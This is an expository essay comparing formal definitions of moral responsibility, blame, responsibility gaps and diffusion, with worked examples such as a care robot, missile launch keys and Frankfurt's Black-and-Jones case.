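The requirement that the harm be *equally* likely makes the definition sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Suppose a soldier who refuses to fire will be replaced by a slightly better marksman, so that refusing would raise the probability of death from 0.999 to 0.9999. Shooting is now the act that makes the death least likely. The soldier meets neither condition, so under the definition he is not responsible for killing the prisoner. Few people who blame the original soldiers would think that a difference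 of less than one in a thousand should excuse this one.

### Degrees of responsibility

Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility. To calculate it, one finds the alternatives that would have made the harm least likely, and picks the one least likely to cause it. The degree is then

(P(harm if a) − P(harm if a′)) + α × (P(a causes the harm) − P(a′ causes the harm)),

where a is the agent's act and a′ is the chosen alternative. If the second difference is negative, it counts as zero. The weight α expresses how much the probability of causing the harm matters compared with the probability of the harm. An agent that isn't responsible at all has a degree of zero.

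The first difference is Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's delta, without their discount for cost. The second assassin in the bomb example has a degree of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, because his second difference is negative. If the soldiers fire simultaneously and each is certain the others will shoot, each has a degree of 0 + α × 1 = α.

The second term matters most when many agents act together. In the earlier example, each of the ten fishermen expected the others to overfish, so his delta was about 3 in a million. But each was almost certain that his overfishing would be one of the causes of the collapse. His degree of responsibility on Beckers's measure is therefore about α. Beckers does not say what value α should have, so we cannot tell whether this share is heavy or trivial.

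His measure can also assign different degrees of responsibility to agents who did the same thing. Suppose two assassins shoot simultaneously. The first is reliable and the second almost never shoots, and both know this about each other. If the first thinks his partner will shoot with probability 0.1, and the second thinks his partner will shoot with probability 0.9, their degrees are 0.9 + α and 0.1 + α respectively. The reliable assassin is more responsible because he had more reason to think the victim's life depended on him. Beckers notes that people made similar judgements in an experiment by Kirfel and Lagnado.

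### Whose knowledge counts

All these calculations use an agent's probabilities, but an agent may have the wrong ones through its own fault. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give two examples. A man drinks several bottles of beer, drives and runs over a pedestrian. He may have sincerely believed that an accident was unlikely. A doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient with a heart condition. The doctor had received literature that warned about this but was too lazy to read it.

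Suppose the doctor thought the drug carried no risk, but the warning implied a 0.2 probability of death. If we use his own probabilities, delta is 0 and he is blameless. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities he should have had, so delta is 0.2 if a harmless alternative was available.

Beckers says informally that an agent should have been able to foresee the outcome, but his formal definition uses the agent's subjective probabilities. Taken literally, it excuses the doctor, since he did not believe any alternative would have made the patient's death less likely. One could replace the doctor's probabilities with better ones, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do, and leave the rest of the definition unchanged. Braham and van Hees recognise that it matters whether agents "knew, could have known, or should have known" what might follow from an act. But they assume that everybody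 knows the consequences of every combination of acts and is uncertain only about what other people will do, so the doctor's kind of ignorance cannot arise in their model.

The formula can use any probabilities, so the hard moral judgement is which ones an agent should have had. The doctor's case is easy because the warning was on his desk. If the warning had appeared only in an obscure journal, somebody would have to decide how much a doctor ought to read. The same applies to a robot that could have consulted a database but did not.

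Another approach is to keep the agent's own probabilities but judge an earlier act. When the doctor put the literature aside unread, he presumably knew that such literature sometimes contains warnings, so by his own estimate he increased the risk to his patients. The driver could have estimated the danger before his first beer. This approach avoids asking what an ideal agent would have believed, but it works only if the agent could at some earlier point see the danger of remaining ignorant or becoming drunk.

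### "Had I known then what I know now"

People often excuse themselves by saying they would have acted differently if they had known more. Pereira and Saptawijaya discuss such excuses in the form "had I known then what I know now". In their foggy version of the Loop case, for example, the bystander could say afterwards that he would have left the lever alone if he had known about the loop.

The excuse works only if the conditional "Had I known that a nurse was free, I would have called" is true, and an agent's utilities can make it false. Suppose that, for the care robot, the injury has a badness of 100 and waking the ward has a badness of 8. Silence has an expected badness of 10 and calling has 8 + 3 = 11, so the robot stays silent. If it had known that a nurse was free, calling would have had a badness of only 8 and it would have called, so the conditional is true. If waking the ward had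 a badness of 12 instead, the robot would have stayed silent even with that knowledge, and the conditional would be false.

A true excuse can still fail, though. The lazy doctor can truthfully say that he would have prescribed something else if he had known about the warning, but his excuse fails because he could easily have found out. It also matters what the agent claims not to have known. Almost anybody who takes a risk and loses can say "had I known how it would turn out, I would not have done it". A driver who reads messages at the wheel would have looked up if he had known that a pedestrian was about to step into the road, but his excuse fails because he knew that one might.

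Evaluating these conditionals requires intervening on what the agent believed. In the robot's case, one can add a variable for its information about the nurses and change that variable's value. A general treatment is harder. Halpern and Pass report that researchers have extended causal models to represent knowledge and belief, but not interventions on beliefs. They therefore restate the Halpern-Pearl definition so that it applies in any framework with a suitable account of counterfactuals, including those that can express "if Alice had believed that the vaccine was effective, she would have taken it".

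### Experiments on ignorant agents

Kovacevic, Kominsky and colleagues (2025), in *The causal role of counterfactuals in responsibility ascriptions to ignorant agents*, tested how people judge someone who causes harm unknowingly. In the first experiment, they recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 284. Each participant read one short story. In one story, Rose parks in a space reserved for disabled people, and as a result a man misses his weekly therapy.

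The story had four versions. In the first, somebody had moved the sign, so Rose could not have known that the space was reserved. In the second, she could have found out only by waiting for an attendant to return from lunch. In the third, she only had to read a sign to find out. In the fourth, she knew. Participants completed the sentence "If only…" four times to say how the outcome could have been avoided. They then rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that Rose was responsible.

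| What Rose could have known | Most common first answer | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the reservation | The information could have been easier to get | 45.7% |
| The facts, with a lot of effort | She could have acted differently, for example by parking elsewhere | 37% |
| The facts, with little effort | She could have informed herself | 86% |
| She already knew | She could have acted differently, for example by parking elsewhere | 81.2% |

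Participants held an agent who didn't know least responsible when the information was unavailable, more responsible when it was hard to get, and most responsible when it was easy to get. Their ratings did not differ significantly between agents who could easily have found out and agents who knew, which fits the judgement that the lazy doctor has no excuse. The ranking also suggests that the effort of finding out matters, so a definition that treats ignorance as either excusable or inexcusable would miss differences in degree.

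Participants who first thought of something the agent could have done also gave higher ratings than those who first thought of the victim or of outside circumstances. The kind of alternative they thought of first statistically accounted for about a quarter of the effect of the story's version on the ratings. This doesn't establish that thinking of the alternative raised the rating, because participants who already considered Rose responsible may have been more likely to think first of what she could have done.

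The second experiment addressed this problem by telling people which alternative to consider. Kovacevic and colleagues recruited 400 people, analysed the answers of 346 and used only the stories in which finding out took a lot of effort. In one, Ian could have run to a bus to ask a woman whether some money belonged to her. Participants completed a sentence whose opening asked one group to suppose that he had done so and the other to suppose that she had checked her pockets.

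Participants who considered the victim's alternative held the agent significantly less responsible than the other group did (p < 0.001). The two groups' ratings of the victim's responsibility did not differ significantly (p = 0.067). The experiment had no group without a prompt, so it cannot show whether one prompt lowered ratings of the agent's responsibility or the other raised them.

Both groups read the same facts, so the difference between their ratings is hard to defend as moral judgement. This gives programmers a reason not to copy human ratings uncritically, and to use definitions that compare all the available acts instead of whichever one comes to mind. The effect of effort in the first experiment is easier to defend, because the stories really did differ in the effort required.

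Kirfel and Lagnado, whose work Kovacevic and colleagues build on, have a theory of why ignorance excuses. When an agent didn't know, people imagine what would have happened if it had known. The agent might have done the same thing anyway, so people see a weaker causal connection between the agent and the harm.

Later work by Kirfel and others complicates this explanation. People infer that agents who chose to remain ignorant would have acted the same way had they known, and excuse them less. This belief therefore seems to increase responsibility when ignorance is deliberate, but reduce it in the earlier case. This may be because people also consider why the agent was ignorant, and take deliberate ignorance as evidence that it did not care.

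### The care-robot case

If a nurse was free, the robot's silence caused the injury under both the Halpern-Pearl definition and CNESS. The robot also knew that a call would lower the risk from 0.1 to 0.03, so on Beckers's account it is responsible for the injury, to a degree of 0.07 + 0.07α. If every nurse was busy, the silence was not a cause and the robot is not responsible for the injury, although it made the same choice with the same information.

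This verdict depends on treating the nurses' availability as a background factor, as the robot's equations do. If availability were an ordinary variable that an intervention could change, then on a night when every nurse was busy, the robot's silence and the lack of a free nurse would each have been enough to keep help away, like the two simultaneous bullets. The silence would then still count as a cause under CNESS, and as part of a cause under the Halpern-Pearl definition.

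## Blame for an outcome the agent had the power to prevent

The logician Pavel Naumov and his co-authors hold an agent responsible for an outcome only if it had the power to prevent that outcome. Under this definition, if two assassins' bullets hit a victim at the same moment, neither is responsible for the death, because neither could have saved the victim by holding his fire. On a causal account, both are responsible.

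By power they mean a strategy that is certain to work. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, call an agent blameworthy for an outcome if two conditions hold:

- The outcome occurred.
- The agent could have done something that would have prevented the outcome whatever anybody else did.

Naumov and Tao's condition is a strict reading of the principle of alternative possibilities. The but-for test changes one agent's act and keeps everybody else's fixed. Naumov and Tao also let the other agents' acts vary, so their condition is harder to meet.

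In California in 2018, a four-year-old boy accidentally killed his two-year-old cousin with a gun that her grandfather had not locked away. In one model of the case, the girl lives if the grandfather hides the gun, and may live or die if he leaves it out. Hiding it would have guaranteed her survival, so he is blameworthy for her death under a definition that blames agents for outcomes they could have prevented. An earlier definition, by the logician Xu, makes agents responsible only for what their acts make unavoidable. Leaving the gun out did not make the death unavoidable, so under that definition the grandfather is not responsible for it.

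### Knowing which strategy would work

An agent can have a strategy to prevent an outcome without knowing which strategy it is. In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, Naumov and Tao (2018) imagine a truck whose brakes fail as it approaches a junction. One of two actions, slowing down or accelerating, will let a driver on the other road avoid the truck, but she doesn't know which because she can't judge the truck's speed.

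| Truck's speed | She slows down | She accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Collision | No collision |
| High | No collision | Collision |

The truck is moving slowly, she slows down, and they collide. Accelerating would have prevented this, so she meets both of the original conditions. Naumov and Tao doubt that a court would find her responsible, and they add a knowledge condition, which requires a single strategy that would have prevented the outcome in every situation the agent could not distinguish from the real one. Neither slowing down nor accelerating prevents a collision at both speeds, so she is not to blame. A self-driving car that received the truck's exact speed by radio and still slowed down would be to blame.

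The condition concerns only what the agent knew before acting, so a murderer who never learns that his victim died is still to blame for the death.

Because the knowledge condition requires certainty, it would excuse a great deal of recklessness. Few medical treatments or emergency manoeuvres are certain to work. Suppose the driver was 90% sure that the truck was slow. Slowing down then carried a 0.9 risk of a collision and accelerating a 0.1 risk, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's delta is 0.8. Under the knowledge condition she is still blameless, because accelerating might have failed. The condition could instead require a strategy that the agent knew had, say, at least a 0.95 probability of success, but one would then have to defend that threshold.

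People who choose to remain ignorant are less easily excused under this condition. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) extends it to decisions with several steps, where an agent is responsible if at any step it knew how to prevent the outcome. The doctor who left the drug warning unread could have read it and then prescribed something safer. If he knew that reading it would tell him which drug was safe, he knew how to prevent the outcome.

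Sometimes one party knows how another could prevent a harm. *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (2019) discusses the killing of a woman named Tatiana. Her parents could have saved her but did not know how, while a university knew what they could do. The parents are therefore not to blame under the knowledge condition, but the university can be to blame for failing to warn them.

### The yellow light

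*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) applies the strategic definition to agents who act one after another. To be blamed, an agent must have had a strategy that, given the earlier acts, would have prevented the outcome whatever later agents did.

They begin with an accident in which Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry ran into the back of his car. The uncle broke his neck but recovered. In their model, the lorry hits the car if the uncle brakes, whether or not the lorry driver brakes too. If the uncle drives on, nobody is hurt. Only the uncle could have prevented the collision, so in the model he is responsible for it and the lorry driver is not.

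Many people would say the opposite, since drivers should leave enough room to stop. A defender of the definition can reply that the model starts too late. A few seconds earlier, the lorry driver could have dropped back far enough to stop whatever the car in front did. If we add this choice to the model, he also had a strategy to prevent the collision, so he is responsible. But the uncle is still responsible too, because he could have prevented the collision by driving on.

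A defender can also say that the definition only identifies who had control over the outcome, and that fault is a separate question. The uncle braked because he was trying to obey the law, while the lorry driver may have been following too closely. This is a fair reply, but a court would then need a standard of proper driving before it could use the verdict. Jiang and Naumov make neither reply. They think the uncle, a nuclear physicist, must have known that the lorry had far more inertia than his car.

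Definitions based on probability have the same problem. Once the lorry driver could no longer stop, nothing he could do would have lowered the risk, so his delta is also zero.

### Responsibility gaps and diffusion

In their paper on responsibility gaps, Naumov and Tao describe the procedure for launching American Minuteman missiles. The President must order the launch, and two officers must then turn their keys at the same time. The keys are 12 feet apart, so one officer cannot turn both.

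If the missiles launch, all three people are responsible, because any one of them could have stopped the launch. This is diffusion of responsibility, in which several agents are responsible for the same outcome. Each can then blame the others or wait for somebody else to intervene.

Suppose instead that an enemy attacks and the President does not order a launch in return. The President could not have guaranteed one, because either officer might have refused to turn a key. The officers could not have launched without an order. Nobody is therefore responsible for the failure to retaliate, which makes it a responsibility gap. (Other writers also speak of a responsibility gap when an AI system causes harm but lacks the moral agency needed to bear responsibility.)

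There is also a responsibility gap if the President gives the order and only one officer turns the key. The other officer's refusal passes the but-for test, since the missiles would have launched if he had turned his key too. But he could not have guaranteed the launch, because his colleague might have refused.

Making people act in turn can remove a responsibility gap. In an example from Jiang and Naumov, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition where a woman and a man from each team must wear the same colour. Each has a red, a white and a blue costume. They choose without consulting one another, pick three different colours and are disqualified. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so nobody is responsible. If Ann had chosen first, Bob and Charles could each have matched her, so both would be responsible for the disqualification. If Ann had chosen last, she could have matched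 either man, so only she would be responsible.

Even when agents decide in order, there may be no one responsible under the strict reading. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose the board decides first and refuses. It could not have guaranteed clemency, because the governor might have said no, and the governor cannot overrule the board. Under the strict reading, then, neither is responsible for the execution, even if the prisoner was innocent. Yet the board's refusal made the execution certain, so the board is responsible under a definition like Xu's. The strict reading seems to leave out something that matters morally.

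### Procedures without gaps or diffusion

Naumov and Tao prove that when everybody can see the earlier moves, the only kind of yes-or-no procedure that avoids gaps entirely is what they call an elected dictatorship. However such a procedure unfolds, it reaches a point where one person can guarantee either outcome.

The first half of the proof is that an elected dictatorship has no gaps, because somebody who could have guaranteed either outcome could have prevented whichever one occurred. The other half starts at the first point where anybody can guarantee an outcome. Suppose that Ann can then guarantee "yes" but not "no". She can follow her strategy for "yes" while the others happen to act in ways that never give her the power to guarantee "no". Nobody else can gain that power either, because two people cannot guarantee opposite outcomes at once. This leaves a gap, because the procedure ends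 in "yes" although nobody could ever guarantee "no".

A decision procedure may ensure that someone is responsible for every outcome and still not assign responsibility sensibly. In one example, a dean can decide a question herself or leave it to three colleagues, who vote by secret ballot. If she leaves it to them, she is responsible for whatever they decide, because she could have decided the question differently herself. Her colleagues are not responsible, because none of them could guarantee a majority.

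The theorem is also narrow, because it requires somebody to be responsible for both outcomes, even if one is good. If only a launch counts as bad, the missile procedure has no gaps, even though nobody in it is a dictator. The theorem also fails when there is a third option, such as "maybe". One person may then be able to block any single option, and so be responsible for whichever one results, without being able to guarantee any of them.

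When people cannot see every earlier move, someone may have the power to prevent an outcome without knowing how. Suppose Alice holds out a long and a short straw, and Bob draws one without knowing which is which. He could have drawn the other, but he is not responsible because he did not know how to get the straw he wanted. A procedure has no responsibility gaps if it always reaches a point where somebody knows how to guarantee either outcome. Every procedure without gaps reaches a point where somebody can guarantee either outcome and knows how to guarantee at least one. Naumov and Tao show that the converse of each statement is false.

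Diffusion, where more than one agent is responsible for the same outcome, is about as hard to avoid. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) gives the example of a bill that Congress passes and the President vetoes, and Congress then fails to override the veto. The President could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto, so both are responsible for its failure. Naumov and Tao prove that if agents act in turn and see the earlier moves, only an elected dictatorship can avoid diffusion. With two agents, one of them must be a dictator from the start.

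Having a dictator is not enough to prevent diffusion, however. Congress can guarantee that a bill passes or fails, whatever the President does, but responsibility for the failed bill is still diffuse. A majority vote by secret ballot avoids diffusion without a dictator, but the theorem does not cover it because people vote simultaneously. Such a vote also creates a responsibility gap, because nobody is responsible for the result.

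### Checking a procedure

Jiang and Naumov study how hard it is to check a procedure for these faults when each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and a logical formula specifies which combinations of acts are acceptable. Listing every combination becomes impractical as the number of agents grows, since forty agents with two options each have about a trillion possible combinations.

A procedure has no gaps if, for every unacceptable combination, some agent had an act that would have led to an acceptable result for every choice by later agents. This condition has three quantifiers, in the order "every, some, every". Jiang and Naumov prove that checking it is Π<sub>3</sub>-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem with this pattern. Checking for diffusion is Π<sub>2</sub>-complete, the equivalent for the pattern "every, some". Surprisingly, checking that a procedure has neither gaps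 nor diffusion is also only Π<sub>2</sub>-complete. Computer scientists know no efficient method for either class and generally expect that none exists.

These results describe the worst case. A program could check the missile procedure almost instantly by listing every combination. The difficulty would matter for large systems of software agents, where a designer might want to prove in advance that somebody will always be answerable.

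### Responsibility for the gap

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) proposes a repair that builds on work by Shi. Two factories beside a river have each stored 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg will kill the fish. Factory A decides whether to dump its pollutant, and factory B decides after seeing what A did. If A dumps, the fish die whatever B does, so B is not responsible. A is not responsible either, because B might have killed the fish even if A had not dumped.

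But A could have ensured that somebody would be responsible for any deaths. If A had held back, B could have saved the fish and would have been responsible if it had killed them. Jiang and Naumov therefore say that A has second-order responsibility, which is responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible. The clemency board has it too, because the governor would have been responsible for any execution if the board had supported clemency.

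Longer chains of decisions need higher orders of responsibility. Suppose the two missile officers turned their keys one after the other instead of together, and the President did not order retaliation. An order would not have ensured that somebody was responsible in the ordinary sense, because the first officer might have refused and left a responsibility gap. But that officer would then have had second-order responsibility, so the President has third-order responsibility.

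Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once in order and an acceptable result was possible, somebody has responsibility of order n or lower for any unacceptable one. Checking whether orders up to d are enough to ensure that somebody is responsible for every unacceptable result is Π<sub>2d+1</sub>-complete, so each further order adds two more alternations between "every" and "some" quantifiers.

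The main alternative is to hold a group responsible, usually the smallest one that could have prevented the outcome. Suppose three factories each have 20 kg of poison, and A holds back but B and then C dump theirs. The smallest group that could still have saved the fish is B and C together. On Jiang and Naumov's approach, only B is responsible, to the second order. They count this as an advantage because it identifies one agent instead of letting two blame each other. But C also dumped enough poison to kill the fish, and it avoids responsibility only because it acted last.

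The repair also gives an odd reason for blaming factory A in the first example, since A's wrong was poisoning the river, not leaving nobody accountable for it. Jiang and Naumov's orders can be used to assign responsibility when nobody is responsible under the strict definition, but they don't measure how serious second- or third-order responsibility is.

### Excuses

Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, start from a weaker condition. They hold an agent passively responsible for an outcome if it could have prevented the outcome, given what the others actually did. The missile officer who refused while his colleague turned the key is responsible in this sense. This condition leaves fewer responsibility gaps, but it relies on hindsight, so Parker and colleagues let agents offer excuses.

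Their example is Anna, a robot that cleans a shopping centre and cannot predict what a customer called Ben will do. Suppose one of her plans completes two tasks if Ben stays and none if he leaves, and her other plan does the reverse. Whichever plan she picks, an accuser may be able to say afterwards that the other would have completed both tasks.

Anna has a weak excuse if Ben could have done something that would have made her plan better than the accuser's alternative. She has such an excuse here, whichever plan she chose. Her responsibility is inexcusable only if the alternative would have been at least as good whatever Ben did. The driver who slowed down in front of the truck has the same kind of excuse, since slowing down would have been right if the truck had been going fast. For the driver, this excuse has the same effect as the knowledge condition.

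Weak excuses are easy to find, because a single unlikely possibility is enough. Parker and colleagues therefore consider strong excuses, which require that the agent's plan could have beaten the alternative by at least as much as the alternative actually beat it. Strong excuses lead to a contradiction. The table shows how many equally important tasks Anna would complete under three plans.

| Anna's plan | If Ben does X | If Ben does Y | If Ben does Z |
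|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

If Anna follows plan 2 and Ben does X, her plan completes three fewer tasks than plan 1 would have. Plan 2 never beats plan 1 by more than two tasks, so she has no strong excuse for choosing plan 2 and should have preferred plan 1. By the same reasoning, she should prefer plan 2 to plan 3, and plan 3 to plan 1. No choice satisfies all three preferences, so Parker and colleagues keep weak excuses.

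The difficulty arises partly because Anna doesn't know how likely each of Ben's choices is. If she knew that he nearly always does X, she could choose plan 1 and, if it failed, defend her choice by citing the odds. Without probabilities, she can still plan for the worst case. Parker and colleagues prove that a plan minimises the worst passive responsibility she might incur exactly when it minimises her worst possible regret. Regret here is the gap between what she achieves and the best she could have achieved given what Ben did.

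### Shares of responsibility

An election shows why one might want degrees of responsibility instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Chockler and Halpern compare a candidate who wins 6–5 with one who wins 11–0, using the same measure as in the fishermen example, 1/(1 + k). In the 6–5 election, any one of the winner's six voters could have changed the result by switching sides, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. In the 11–0 election, five others would have to switch before one voter's switch could change the result, so k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

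An agent's degree of responsibility depends on which changes the model allows. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives an example in which one voter controls eight votes, enough to decide the election, and another controls fewer. If the first voter can split his votes 4–4, the second voter would decide the result in that case, so he has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. This would be true even if the second voter had one vote and the first had 1,000. If the first voter has to cast all his votes the same way, the second can never decide the result.

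Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it should expect to have, given what it knows and believes. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle contains live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the merits of alternative acts, so they do not offer this as a complete account of moral blame.

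Their degrees of responsibility can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a total. In the close election, the six winning voters' degrees add up to 6. Mu and Najib instead divide a total using the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. The method adds agents to a group one at a time, measures how much each raises the risk by joining, and averages these increases over every possible order. The calculation assumes that agents in the group act as they actually did and that those outside it do whatever best prevents the harm.

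In the earlier example of two cars at an icy junction, braking fails with probability 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second. The table shows the risk of a crash for each possible group.

| Cars that do not brake | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| First car only | 0.6 |
| Second car only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

The first car raises the risk by 0.48 if it joins first and by 0.8 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 0.64. The second car raises the risk by 0.08 or 0.4, so its share is 0.24. Neither car bears the remaining 0.12, because that risk would have remained even if both had braked.

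Mu and Najib show that such shares have several desirable properties. For example, agents that contribute equally receive equal shares, and an agent's share never falls when its influence grows. But an agent can lower its share by being less able to prevent harm. If the second car's brakes did not work at all, its share would be 0 and the first car's would be 0.8. This is reasonable if the ice was the only problem, but not if the owner had neglected the brakes. In that case, as with the lorry driver, the model would have to include the owner's earlier decision.

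The method can also be used on the two elections. The table compares the results for each winning voter, assuming a secret ballot.

| Result | Responsible on the strict strategic reading? | Chockler and Halpern's degree | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | No | 1 | 1/6 |
| 11–0 | No | 1/6 | 1/11 |

On the strict reading, even a voter in the 6–5 election is not responsible, because he could not have guaranteed a different result. Chockler and Halpern measure how close each voter came to deciding the election, so the degree of responsibility falls steeply as the margin grows. The Shapley shares add up to 1 in both elections, so they are better suited to dividing a fixed penalty or compensation payment.

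### The care-robot case

A call would have prevented the fall only if a nurse was free, and the robot did not know whether one was. No act was guaranteed to protect the patient, so on the strict reading the robot is not responsible for the injury. It also has Parker and colleagues' weak excuse, because staying silent would have been the better choice if the patient had been steady.

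## The view that blame does not require an alternative

On the strict strategic reading, a murderer is not responsible for his victim's death if somebody else stood ready to kill the victim anyway. Many philosophers think he is still responsible, and they trace the mistake to the principle of alternative possibilities. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) named the principle and argued that it is false.

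The principle mattered to an older dispute about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If determinism is true and means that nobody could have done otherwise, the principle implies that nobody is responsible for anything. Philosophers on both sides accepted the principle and argued about whether determinism removes alternatives.

### Black and Jones

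Frankfurt begins with a case in which Jones has decided to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics and acts only out of fear, we excuse him. But he might act on his original decision, even though the threat would have been enough to make him give in. Frankfurt thinks Jones is then fully responsible, because the threat did not influence him. One could object that Jones still had an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and taken the penalty.

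To avoid this objection, Frankfurt replaces the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain act but prefers not to reveal this. Black watches Jones make up his mind and will intervene only if Jones is about to decide against the act. Black would then use hypnosis, a potion or direct manipulation of Jones's brain to make him decide on it and do it. (Readers can substitute any method that would, on their own theory, leave Jones unable to do otherwise.) Jones decides on the act for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

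Frankfurt argues that Black could be removed from the story without changing what Jones did or why. "I couldn't help it" is a good excuse only when it explains why someone acted. Frankfurt therefore proposes that being unable to do otherwise excuses people only if it is the sole reason they acted. Someone who had no choice but also really wanted to do it may still be responsible.

Computer scientists who formalise the principle often cite this paper as its source, which can suggest that Frankfurt endorsed it. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (2019) defines blameworthiness through the principle, quoting his wording. *Blameworthiness in Security Games* (2019) does the same but adds that he discusses its "many limitations", such as coercion. This understates his view, and coercion is not his counterexample. Naumov and Tao are more careful, crediting him with naming the principle and noting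 its dominant role. The formal definitions don't need Frankfurt's support, but the paper cited for them argues against them.

### The formal verdicts on Jones

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a version in which Black wants Jones to kill Smith. Jones poisons Smith's drink, and Smith dies. If Jones had not poisoned the drink, Black would have given him a loaded gun and persuaded him to shoot Smith.

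The poisoning fails the but-for test because Smith would have died anyway. It is still an actual cause under the Halpern-Pearl definition, because Smith lives if we remove the poison and hold fixed the fact that Black did not persuade Jones to shoot.

Jones's degree of blameworthiness depends on how likely Black was to succeed. If the poison is certain to kill and Jones would lose nothing by holding back, his degree is 1 − p, where p is the probability that Smith would have died without the poison. It is 0 if Black was certain to succeed and rises as Black's success becomes less likely.

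On Beckers's causal account, Jones is responsible even if he was certain that Black would succeed. If Jones had held back, Smith would have been just as likely to die, but the cause would have been Jones's later shot rather than his holding back.

On the strict strategic reading, Jones is not responsible because nothing he could have done would have guaranteed Smith's survival, even if Black would probably have lost interest.

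| Probability Jones gives to Black succeeding | Actual cause? | Degree of blameworthiness | Beckers's degree of responsibility | Responsible on the strict strategic reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 1 | 1 + α | No |
| 0.9 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 + α | No |
| 1 | Yes | 0 | α | No |

The first row covers the many versions of the story in which Jones has never heard of Black. Jones is then to blame under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, as he is for Frankfurt, but for a different reason, that he thought Smith's life depended on what he did. The two accounts differ when Jones knows that Black is certain to succeed and poisons Smith anyway, for his own reasons. Frankfurt's argument still makes Jones fully responsible, like the man who knew about the threat but ignored it, while the formula sets his degree of blame at 0.

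The strategic account also leaves a responsibility gap, because Black could not have saved Smith once Jones had poisoned him. Jiang and Naumov address this by giving Jones second-order responsibility, because if he had held back, Black could have chosen to spare Smith and would therefore have been responsible for killing him. But Frankfurt points out that a machine could play Black's part. If the machine has no choice, Smith's death was unavoidable from the start and nobody is responsible under Jiang and Naumov's account.

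### The defence of the zero

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defend the degree of 0 with an example they consider more realistic. Jones votes for Smith in an election, and the army will install Smith if he loses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find it reasonable to say that Jones's degree of blameworthiness for Smith's coming to power is 0 if the army is certain to succeed. They add that nobody could be certain of this, so in practice the degree would be positive.

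The election is a poor guide to the poisoning, because voting for somebody is not usually wrong. The example is more useful if Jones stuffs the ballot box. He may still not be to blame for Smith's coming to power, but he is clearly to blame for the fraud. Zero blame is easier to accept as a judgement about one outcome than about Jones.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can use this distinction, since they always measure blame for a named outcome. An accuser could choose "Smith dies of poison" instead of "Smith dies". Jones's degree of blame for that outcome is 1, because Black would have used a gun.

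But this doesn't fully answer the objection. The poisoning is so serious because it killed Smith, yet on this measure Jones bears no blame for the death, and only because somebody else was prepared to commit murder. If two people each know that the other is certain to kill Smith if they don't, whichever of them kills him has a degree of blame of 0 for his death. A killer could not get the same result by hiring his own backup, because we could blame him for hiring one, but he could benefit from an enemy Smith already had.

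Frankfurt's original case raises a further problem for Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who count an act as intended only if the agent had at least two to choose from. In that case Black controls the decision itself, so Jones has only one possible act. By their definition, Jones did not intend to do what he did, although he decided to do it for his own reasons. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could avoid this result by including the act that Black would have blocked among Jones's options. They say they set aside questions of free will and assume agents always have choices.

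### Small alternatives and reasonable expectations

Defenders of the principle have replied that Jones did have a small alternative. He could have refrained from deciding *on his own* to do what Black wanted, and Black would then have forced him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and reports John Martin Fischer's answer that they are not robust enough to matter. If Black had stepped in, he would have controlled what Jones did, and it is hard to see how the possibility of being controlled could make Jones responsible for what he actually did.

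David Widerker's reply is that blaming Jones is unreasonable. He asks Frankfurt what Jones should have done instead. Frankfurt cannot answer that Jones should have decided differently, because this was not in his power. Capes, in *The W-Defense Defended*, sets out the argument in two premises:

- A person is blameworthy for an act only if it would have been reasonable to expect him not to do it.
- It is not reasonable to expect a person not to do something he could not have avoided.

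The principle follows, at least for blame. Capes supports the second premise with an example of a child drowning near two people on a beach. Sandy can swim out to her, but George is recovering from open heart surgery and can't. We can reasonably expect Sandy, but not George, to rescue the child, and the obvious explanation is that only Sandy can.

Frankfurt rejected the first premise, arguing that whatever made it unreasonable to expect Jones to act differently had nothing to do with why he acted. Michael McKenna similarly asks us to look at what Jones did and his reasons for doing it. George's case doesn't settle the disagreement, because George's inability explains why he stayed on the beach, whereas Black's presence doesn't explain what Jones did.

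Capes thinks both sides are partly right. In his version, Jones decides on his own to break a promise, but a neuroscientist would have forced him to make that decision if he had not. Capes holds that Jones is blameworthy for deciding on his own to break the promise, which he could have avoided, but not for deciding to break it, which he could not have avoided. Critics call this distinction artificial. Capes answers that Widerker's premises justify it, because we could reasonably expect Jones not to make the decision on his own.

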